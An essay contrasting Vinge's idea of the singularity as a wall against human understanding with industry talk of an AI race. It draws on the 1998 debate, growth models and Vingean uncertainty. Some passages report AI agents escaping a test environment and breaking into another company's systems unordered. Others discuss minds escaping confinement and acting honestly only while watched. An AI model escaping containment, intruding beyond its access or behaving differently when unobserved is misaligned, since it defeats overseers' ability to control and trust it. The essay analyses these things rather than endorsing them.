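# The technological singularity as a limit of human understanding, and the case against racing to reach it

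## Background: the singularity and the AI race

The technological singularity is a possible future point after which greater-than-human intelligence drives events and human models of the world no longer work. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the phrase this meaning in a 1993 essay. An AI race is a competition among companies or states to be the first to build machine intelligence at or above the human level. The heads of AI companies now use both ideas, sometimes within the same month, but the two are hard to reconcile. People in a race normally know what the prize is, and if the singularity is what Vinge took it to be, it is hard to see how anyone could describe the prize in detail beforehand.

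### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. A chess program that beats every living player is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Neither term has an agreed threshold, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), so people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about what to call it.

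Elon Musk and Yann LeCun disagreed in public on 22 November 2026 about whether superintelligence had arrived. A mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, and said that he had found it with Claude. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, responded that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and Musk has billions of hours of training data. Somebody pointed out that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training. LeCun has the stronger case on the usual definition, which requires a system to outdo people in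 virtually all fields, since the proof shows ability only in mathematics. But a system with large gaps could still outdo everyone at mathematics, or at breaking into computers, whether or not we call it superintelligent.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how machines might get from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The machines it designed would be better designers still, and the process would repeat in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) likens this to a factory whose product is better factories. Good thought that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition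 quoted in the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future. This condition is demanding because the machine has to be willing to explain how to control it, and people have to be able to follow the explanation.

Good's argument doesn't imply any particular speed. Suppose the first machine adds 10 points to some measure of design ability, its successor adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on by halves. Ability then rises forever but never gains more than 20 points in total. For an explosion, the gains have to stay the same size or grow from one generation to the next. Researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the industry had not yet closed the loop, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing.

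### "Singularity" then and now

The word "singularity" appeared in this setting before Good's paper, in a tribute to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam published in 1958. Ulam recalled von Neumann saying that technology was changing human life so fast that people seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" (the human race), after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. As Telling the Future quotes it, the remark is about the pace of technology and does not mention machines more intelligent than people. It inspired Vinge, who made superhuman intelligence the cause of the singularity.

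In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Near an "essential" singularity, a worse kind, the function neither approaches a value nor simply goes to infinity. Von Neumann may have meant the term technically or may have been using mathematical jargon loosely; one reported remark isn't enough to tell. Physicists use "singularity" for the place inside a black hole where their equations for spacetime no longer make sense. The event horizon surrounding it is a boundary that nothing, not even light, can cross back over. People who talk about AI shift between these two images from physics, the failure of a theory and the point of no return.

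Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest of the essay is calmer. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps working robots in 2027, and he described the use of AI to speed up AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. But he wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards," and he expected each wonder to become routine soon after it came. People in the 2030s, he thought, would still love their families and swim in lakes.

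In Altman's view, the future baffles people because it is far off, and they come to understand it as they get closer. If he is right, people never reach the point Vinge describes, where they can no longer understand what is happening. Altman points out that people found new work after the industrial revolution, and that between 2020 and 2025 they got used to AI that would have sounded absurd to them in 2020. This is decent evidence that people adapt to new tools, but weaker evidence about Vinge's case, because people remained the most capable thinkers in both periods and neither period shows what happens when they are not.

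In January 2026 Musk went further, claiming on Peter Diamandis's podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He compared it to an event horizon and expected it to lead to an age of abundance. He also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity". Electrek (2026), a news site that follows Tesla closely, noted that in 2024 he had predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when 2025 ended without it. That record is a good reason to discount Musk's dates, but a weaker reason to doubt the others who took up the word. Axios reported that Altman told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has placed humanity in its "foothills". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

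These men seem to mean that AI has begun to speed up the development of AI, or that there is no going back. None of them claimed to have stopped understanding the world. Axios uses the first sense, defining the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Fair Observer's definition is closer to Vinge's, because it has AI improving itself faster than people can understand or control. The difference matters because AI development could accelerate while people still understood all of it. From here on, "the singularity" has Vinge's meaning, except where other people are quoted or paraphrased.

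### The race

Governments, like companies, talk about AI as a race. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 measures. Its coordinator, David Sacks, argued that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. An executive order that November described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Both details come from the Common Dreams opinion piece, which opposes the policy.

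President Trump put it more briefly on 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. At Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, a reporter asked him whether the industry should do so or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins." WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, a reprint of the Associated Press report, adds that he expected winning to help with the risks as well. In that sentence, Trump did not say what the winner would win. Sacks had named economic and military leadership, but that prize assumes a world that still works much as it does now.

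The race is visible in company budgets. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, with most of the increase going to AI infrastructure. The bottom of that range was $115 billion in January, and Meta has raised it in every quarterly report since. These figures come from *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article about Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's Superintelligence Labs. On 22 November, Wang published an unusually plain statement of what the competitors think they are racing towards.

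"Superintelligence is arriving," wrote Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build it. He was reacting to the Riemann announcement, which he credited to "an alien mind that we don't understand", and he expected models to automate all of AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement. In a longer extract in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he forecast that nearly every field could advance "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor." This is close to Vinge's idea of the singularity, though Wang doesn't use the word.

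Wang wrote as though the proof were sound, but nobody had yet checked it, as Giella reported the next day in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). Wang rejected the view that superintelligence is inevitable, and after the backlash he repeated that "this path is not inevitable". He did not promise that Meta would slow down or stop, an omission that the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian noted in a Common Dreams news report. Nine days after Wang's post, Altman predicted on stage at an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

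The systems behind these statements are already capable. Telling the Future reports that Anthropic's models wrote 80% of the company's new code in May 2026, by its own count, and that OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. In July, during an internal security test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) set up a message board to trade techniques, and some of them escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Common Dreams opinion piece reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and that no human had ordered the attack.

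### A puzzle in one sentence

The Spectator Australia's *The race to superintelligence* (July 2025) defines winning as a company's models being first to reach AGI and then superintelligence. "No one quite knows what superintelligence will do (we're not smart enough)", the writer says, but it is clear that whoever owns the winning model "will wield unimaginable power" and dominate the world like a new Alexander the Great. That sentence combines the singularity, as a limit on what humans can understand, with a confident prediction about the race, and the writer does not appear to notice the tension between them.

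The two halves of the sentence are odd together, though each is easy to accept alone. A mind far better than ours would presumably do things we could not foresee, and a company would presumably be powerful if it owned something better than its rivals at everything. But Alexander had power because his soldiers obeyed him, and anyone who predicts that an owner will wield a superintelligence is likewise predicting that it will do roughly what the owner wants. According to the first half of the sentence, nobody knows this. A few paragraphs later, the writer even wonders whether a superintelligence would care about humanity at all.

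Perhaps one can know who will come out on top without knowing how, or perhaps the writer was picturing a very good tool and calling it superintelligence. The sentence doesn't make clear which, and Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is even less clear. It is hard to see how anyone can be so sure of the prize while knowing so little about the machine that is supposed to deliver it.

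## What Vinge meant by a point beyond human understanding

Vernor Vinge came to the idea of the singularity through a problem with writing fiction. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University, and he wanted the futures in his stories to follow from what technology was likely to do. Once he took seriously the idea of machines more intelligent than people, he found he could say nothing realistic about the years after they appeared. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, as he recalled in an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. The following January he published the idea in a 900-word column in the magazine Omni. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls that column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity."

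### The black hole and the opaque wall

In the column, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then go through a change he called "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", after which people would no longer understand the world. He compared the future to the centre of the black hole, whereas Altman and Musk talk about the event horizon. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at the centre "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down."

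Vinge thought the problem already troubled some science fiction writers, because it ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future. A writer who sets a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, "needs a nuclear war in between" to keep the world intelligible. The writer could describe the far future only by supposing that something had stopped people from reaching the singularity.

Ten years later, Vinge wrote the essay that most people now cite, for a NASA symposium in March 1993. In the abstract, he forecasts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after (Vinge, 1993, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a copy of the symposium text). *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different text of the same essay, defines the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded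 and a new reality rules."

The version steven0461 quotes in *Event Horizon Thesis*, on the AI Alignment Forum, lacks the word "old" and says that "our models must be discarded". Vinge probably didn't weigh the word, but it changes the claim. If only the old models fail, people may be able to find new ones, which would be impossible if all human models fail. Vinge also didn't list the models he had in mind. Presumably they include the everyday assumptions behind economics and politics, for example that people do the inventing, that they need wages, and that governments are made up of people.

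Vinge described four ways in which technology might produce a superhuman intelligence. Programmers might build one in a computer, which is what the AI companies are now trying to do. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users. A person and a computer might become so closely connected that the pair would count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the brain directly. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He still considered those dates reasonable in notes he wrote in 2003, which are included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013).

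Vinge expected an enormous change mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because a species can test an idea only by living or dying by it. People can imagine the possibilities instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running the same kind of simulation much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals.

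That explains why progress might speed up, but not why people would fail to understand it. In the 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge argued separately that the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". This argument is weak, because the creative impetus behind a coral reef didn't come from people either, and biologists understand reefs fairly well. But the remark shows that Vinge was proposing a cause, intelligence greater than human, and an effect, the failure of human models. Without greater intelligence, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

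In the 1993 essay, Vinge returned to the trouble with fiction, describing "an opaque wall across the future". Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay consistent with known science, had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now they were finding it in the near future. Even empires within the solar system, and not just galactic ones, now seemed to belong to beings beyond the human. In 2003 Vinge joked that his colleagues had "a bag of tricks" for denying superhuman machines or keeping them away from the plot. The SF Encyclopedia describes some of these tricks. Charles Stross set *Singularity Sky* well after its singularity. In *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge had his characters spend the crucial years in suspended time and emerge to find everyone else gone.

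Those novels are good evidence that the wall gets in the way of novelists, but weaker evidence about the future. A novelist needs a detailed setting and characters whose motives readers can share, while a forecaster needs much less, perhaps only a rough idea of whether people will still be alive.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence while arguing that nobody could keep one locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their homes, with little access to the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of planning by the prisoner would take about five minutes of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get out. He called this kind of mind, human in quality but much faster, "weak superhumanity".

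Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-level mind running faster, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be. He compared it to running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no, since the extra time would not enable the dog to understand human concepts such as a mortgage.

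A person with enough time could in principle follow the reasoning of a weakly superhuman mind, because each step is one that a person could have taken. There might be far too many steps to follow in practice, but people can handle large amounts of work by dividing it up or asking for a summary. A strongly superhuman mind might be beyond human understanding in a stricter sense, because it might take individual steps that no person could follow in any amount of time. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence were based on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity.

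Vinge speculated about what strongly superhuman minds might be like. They would probably communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Parts of one mind might copy themselves or merge with parts of another, and self-awareness might expand or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Even a person who only wanted to live forever would face a difficulty, Vinge thought. Their mind would start repeating itself after a few thousand years if it never grew, and if it did grow, it might end up with little fellow feeling for the person it had been.

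This is why Vinge concluded that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil." It is easy to read that line as saying that nothing would matter any more, or that superhuman minds would be wicked, but he meant something narrower. The classical frame, as he described it, assumes isolated minds that never change and that exchange only a trickle of information. Blame, for example, needs somebody who did the deed and is still around to answer for it. If two minds merge for an afternoon, do some harm and separate again, it isn't obvious whom to blame, or even how many candidates there are. (The word "winner" has a similar problem, since it assumes that whoever enters the race is still there at the end of it.)

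Vinge expected some ethical notions to survive, and he speculated about rules that would distinguish self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between them. He also thought people might keep the knowledge, thought and memory they value. The essay that made the opaque wall famous therefore also described things beyond it. Either the wall was less opaque than he said or he didn't believe his own descriptions, and his critics soon asked him which was true.

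### What Vinge kept and gave up in 1998

The economist Robin Hanson organised the questioning. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that conversations about the singularity tended to wander too widely for anyone to examine the idea critically. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and the discussion continued for two weeks in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

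Several of the commentators objected to the word "unknowable". Hanson complained that it had become a mental block that stopped intelligent people from thinking about the future past a certain date, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way. Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against the view that any mind at the human level could understand higher minds in a general way, if perhaps slowly. Intuitively, he still favoured the strong claim that humans cannot understand a superhuman world at all, but a more level-headed picture had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He was prepared to defend a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and would be harder for people to know.

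In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He left everything else open. He said he enjoyed speculating about the world after the singularity, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

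The two points don't mention speed, so a slow singularity would still be a singularity in Vinge's sense. In the same message, he named a "very hard takeoff", a very fast passage from roughly human to superhuman intelligence, as the most likely outcome. But he also allowed for a soft, or slow, takeoff and for no singularity at all. His definitions of these terms varied. In the notes of 2003, a hard takeoff lasts a few hundred hours and a soft one takes decades or longer. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and a soft one takes years.

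The two points don't mention infinity either. Vinge told several of the commentators that he had never meant anything would become infinite, and he thought the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. Explaining his choice of word again in 2005, he said that in mathematics a singularity is a place where a function loses some regular property, and the function need not become infinite there. For example, the graph of the absolute value of x is a V, finite everywhere, with a corner at zero where the slope is undefined. In physics, he added, a singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before.

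On 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He now disagreed mainly about timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that our descendants in a billion years might be hard to imagine, but Vinge was suggesting that the same change could take a few years once superhuman machines arrived. Hanson could find no analysis behind this beyond the idea that progress speeds up as processors do. He thought history counted against that idea, because progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years in which human brains ran at the same speed, and because a century of ever faster computers had made little difference. The second objection is weaker now than in 1998, since the computers of that century did no research of their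 own.

After reading Vinge's two points, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" on the mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept in mind, but now it seemed that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

This is a little unfair. Big changes can be easy to understand, as the spread of electric light was, and Vinge claimed that these would not be. But Hanson was right that the claim had become hard to test. Vinge never said how much less understandable progress would have to be, or to whom. Damien Sullivan, a participant in the 1998 discussion, argued that by a loose enough standard the singularity had already happened, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and companies routinely produce things too complicated for any of their employees to grasp. Ruling out such examples would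 require explaining the word "qualitatively", and nobody in the discussion did so.

### What can happen without the singularity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the commentators, noticed that people were using "singularity" to mean at least three things, which he called verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability. Verticality means that technology advances extremely fast, and superintelligence means that somebody creates minds well beyond human ones. Unpredictability, in his strict sense, means that people cannot know what the world will be like after some point. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, and Bostrom wanted to know which of them belonged to the definition. This matters because each can occur without the others.

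Technology could advance very fast without superintelligence. Bostrom's example was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected it to bring very rapid progress by ordinary standards, though the difficulty of designing complicated products would hold it back. Vinge agreed, and thought that without superhuman minds to handle the complexity, progress would eventually level off. To explain how this might happen, he proposed a half-serious law called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which says that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. If hardware doubles in power every two years, software improves by the same fixed amount every two years, so a thousandfold increase in hardware power, about ten doublings, would improve software by only ten equal steps.

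Superintelligence could also arrive without a burst of progress. Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, argued that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and institutions. He expected progress to surge, perhaps impressively, but not to overturn all the old rules overnight. His argument depends on how much a superintelligence could do by thought alone, which nobody could have known in 1998.

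The speed of a change also doesn't determine how predictable it is. Bacteria in a fresh dish may double every twenty minutes, and a student can calculate their growth by hand until the food runs out. The weather isn't speeding up, but detailed forecasts fail beyond a couple of weeks.

Bostrom disputed the link Vinge drew between superintelligence and unpredictability. He thought people could predict some things about a world run by superintelligences. They would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, for instance, and if several were competing, economic reasoning would still explain part of what they did. If their makers had managed to give them particular values, those values would help predict the rest of their behavior. He added that if nothing were predictable, nobody would have a reason to try to influence the future. Unpredictability without superintelligence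 is even easier to imagine, since a large nuclear war would make the future unpredictable.

Bostrom also asked what people should say if fast progress and superintelligence both arrived but the world stayed predictable. They could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. He granted that the question was purely verbal. Under the definition used here, there would have been no singularity, because superhuman intelligence must cause human models to fail. The definition does not require fast progress, which Vinge considered only a plausible side effect.

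Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also took part, sorted the meanings differently. In what he called a transcension, people turn into something completely different. At an inflexion point, progress reaches its top speed and begins to slow, as in the middle of an S-shaped curve. A wall, or prediction horizon, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much because everything has become too strange. Any of these can happen without the others. A country that is fitting its homes with telephones passes an inflexion point about halfway through, but its people aren't transformed and can still understand what is happening. A transcension or a wall could come while progress was still speeding up. A wall depends partly on the observer, so there may be nothing superhuman behind it. People who were changing gradually into something else might understand each stage as they reached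 it.

Vinge accepted that the wall was part of what he meant, but a wall that depends on the observer can move. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued in the exchange among Finney and colleagues that the singularity is always in the future and nobody will ever reach it, since people who become more intelligent can see further ahead. Altman's view that each wonder turns into routine is a milder version of the same idea. Vinge conceded that "horizon" would be the right word for a person who became more than human. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human being, and because "horizon" implies that the same person walks up to it and past it. He compared the change to the growth of an embryo into a child, whom it would be odd to call an enhanced embryo.

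So the singularity is beyond the understanding of people as they are now. Vinge left open whether improved people would understand it, though that would be of limited help to anyone who remained unimproved.

Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the risks of AI and had joined the 1998 discussion, proposed the best-known classification. It divides ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, holds that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future then becomes absolutely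 unpredictable. The intelligence explosion school, which goes back to I. J. Good, holds that intelligence can be used to increase intelligence. Its strong claim is that this process accelerates very quickly until it reaches physical limits.

According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends today's curves to forecast the year 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible if the strong event horizon claim is true. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after those minds take over, which is false if the strong explosion claim is true. The strong explosion and event horizon claims also conflict, though less obviously, because the first is a prediction that intelligence will race upwards to its physical limits, and under the second the behaviour of superhuman minds is absolutely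 unpredictable.

The core claims fit together but don't depend on one another. Technology can accelerate without producing a superhuman mind, as in Murphy's Counterpoint, and slow, steady research might eventually produce one without any acceleration. An intelligence explosion could start after decades of stagnation, and technology could keep accelerating without machines ever designing better machines. Somebody could also build a single mind that baffled everyone but never improved itself. Or an explosion might consist of minds that thought as humans do, only faster, and people could in principle follow their work.

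Yudkowsky's label is slightly unfair to Vinge, who by 1998 held absolute unpredictability only as an intuition and defended something closer to the core claim. The division is still useful for interpreting claims made in 2026. The Axios definition, for instance, describes the start of an intelligence explosion. LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about these questions for years, also focuses on that meaning.

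### Growth that reaches infinity, and a date that passed

People still explain the word in terms of infinity, despite Vinge's denials. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, "usually because it’s shot off toward infinity". It applies this to the rate of progress, and to Kurzweil's claim that technological progress follows an exponential trend. This is a fair description of the word's origin in mathematics, but an exponential trend has no such point.

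A quantity x grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size, or dx/dt = ax, where a is a constant. The solution is x = x₀e^(at), where x₀ is the starting value. This gets very large, but it is still finite at any date. Each doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings would take forever.

Now suppose that the rate of growth is proportional to the square of the size, as in dx/dt = x². Starting from a positive value x₀, x becomes infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up. The reciprocal, y = 1/x, changes at the rate −(1/x²) × dx/dt = −1, so it falls steadily from 1/x₀ and reaches zero at time 1/x₀, when x becomes infinite. The full solution is x = x₀/(1 − x₀t). If x starts at 1, it reaches 2 at time 0.5, 4 at time 0.75 and 100 at time 0.99, and it has no value at time 1. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before,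 so infinitely many fit into a finite time.

Yudkowsky once used the same pattern to illustrate how computing might explode. In the version Hanson quoted to the list, computers as capable as people take two years to double their own speed. Because they are then thinking twice as fast, they double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on until computing power becomes infinite after four years. In the exchange among Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it only as an introduction to positive feedback. He said it wasn't a plausible forecast because nothing justified assuming that the doublings could go on forever.

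One forecast of this kind did come with real data. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published in the journal Science a formula for the population of the world. They reasoned that most species compete for limited food, so crowding slows their growth, but that people can communicate and cooperate. More people might then mean better technology, and better technology would allow still faster growth. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The growth rate came out as almost exactly proportional to the square of the population, and the formula was

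N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. When t reaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the population is infinite. The decimal part of the year works out at 13 November, a Friday, and the authors put the date in their title. The day was presumably a joke, since it was also von Foerster's birthday and the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Still, the formula matched the historical estimates to within about 7% on average, and the authors calculated that Napoleon, with the figures available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

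The formula did well for a long time. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule." In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Willms found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, when half the time from 1960 to the predicted date had passed. The figures below show what happened next. The left-hand population column gives the formula's result for each year, and the other gives the approximate real totals.

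| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For 2020, the formula predicted more than three times the real number of people and implied annual growth of about 14%, when the true figure was around 1%. By mid-August 2026, it implied that the population was doubling in about six weeks, which is impossible given the length of a pregnancy. On 13 November, nine days before Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence, there were still somewhat more than 8 billion people.

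The formula failed because it assumed that more people always means faster growth. That had stopped being true decades earlier, as families in one country after another chose to have fewer children. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the break from the formula to around 2000 and attributes it to the lack of any limit on resources in the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because birth rates fell early in rich countries that had plenty of food. The formula also fails for the distant past. Run backwards, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper that introduced the formula acknowledged this and remarked that the assumption about communication would lose its meaning that far back. Its claims about the future were less cautious, though the lack of caution may have been feigned.

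An infinity in a model usually means that somebody has carried an assumption past the point where it holds. We can't learn from the infinity what happens beyond that point. On 12 November 2026, the formula couldn't predict the next day's world population, but anyone could predict it very well by adding a couple of hundred thousand people to the current total.

Von Foerster's model broke down, and people could replace it with a better one because they understood that it had failed because parents were deciding to have smaller families. If Vinge's phrase "our old models" means only that existing models will fail, the singularity might be a larger event of the same sort, with new models following after some years of confusion. The strong claim requires that no human could find the new models, or understand them if a machine explained them. No growth curve can show that, however steep, because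 the curve measures how fast things change and the claim is about what human minds can grasp.

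## What it is not to understand a more capable mind

Vinge planned a story about the first human being with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, an online reference work on AI and mathematics, reprints Vinge's account in its article *Vingean uncertainty*. Campbell was partly right. An author would have to be a brilliant general to think of a truly brilliant general's plan, but any author can write that the general won without describing the plan.

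Somebody who says that people couldn't understand a superhuman mind may therefore mean several different things. People might be unable to:

- predict what the mind will do next
- predict the result of what it does
- follow its reasoning
- check whether its claims are true
- judge whether the result is good

Even in ordinary life, these failures don't always occur together. A dog that has been to the vet before often knows what is about to happen when it makes the trip again. It can't follow the reasoning behind a rabies vaccination, though, and it misjudges the result, since it reacts to the injection as an attack. A patient having a knee operation couldn't have predicted a single cut the surgeon made, but in a few months she can judge the result by whether she can walk upstairs.

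The strong claim, that humans cannot understand a superhuman world at all, presumably means that they would lack all five abilities. But people might lose only some of them, and it would matter a great deal which ones they kept.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Chess federations rate players by a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If the stronger player leads by d points, that player's expected score is

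E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players have an expected score of 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99. A grandmaster rated 2,600 should therefore score about 99 points in 100 games against a club player rated 1,800. The formula is less reliable for such large gaps than for small ones, but the grandmaster is still the clear favorite. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could make this forecast from the two ratings, but neither that person nor the club player could predict the grandmaster's 23rd move.

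Yudkowsky calls this combination of doubt about a mind's actions and confidence about where they lead "Vingean uncertainty." Arbital illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted the moves. But they knew it would try to win, because they had written the procedure it used to choose them.

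The same article describes a hypothetical second machine, RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you gave a 1% chance, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

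So we predict the result from our belief that the machine is trying to win and is good at it, not from a prediction of its moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the everyday example of a friend driving him to the airport. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict which turns the friend will take. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took a completely different route.

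Both examples have limits. If there is an opponent, the predictor can be confident only when the gap in ability is large. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½, a score of 0.58, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points. Nobody could have been sure of that result beforehand, even knowing that both sides wanted to win. The predictor also needs to know the goal. A grandmaster playing her six-year-old nephew may lose on purpose, so her rating is a bad guide to the result unless the predictor knows what she wants.

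People are often unsure what a superintelligence's goal is. According to Arbital, observers can sometimes infer it from the mind's past actions. If those actions have kept producing the same consequence, that consequence may be the goal, and observers can expect more of it. Even without knowing the goal, they may recognise the means. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. This is reasonable, but inference from past behaviour works best while circumstances stay the same. If one assistant is honest by nature and another is honest only because the boss is watching, their records will look the same until the boss is away.

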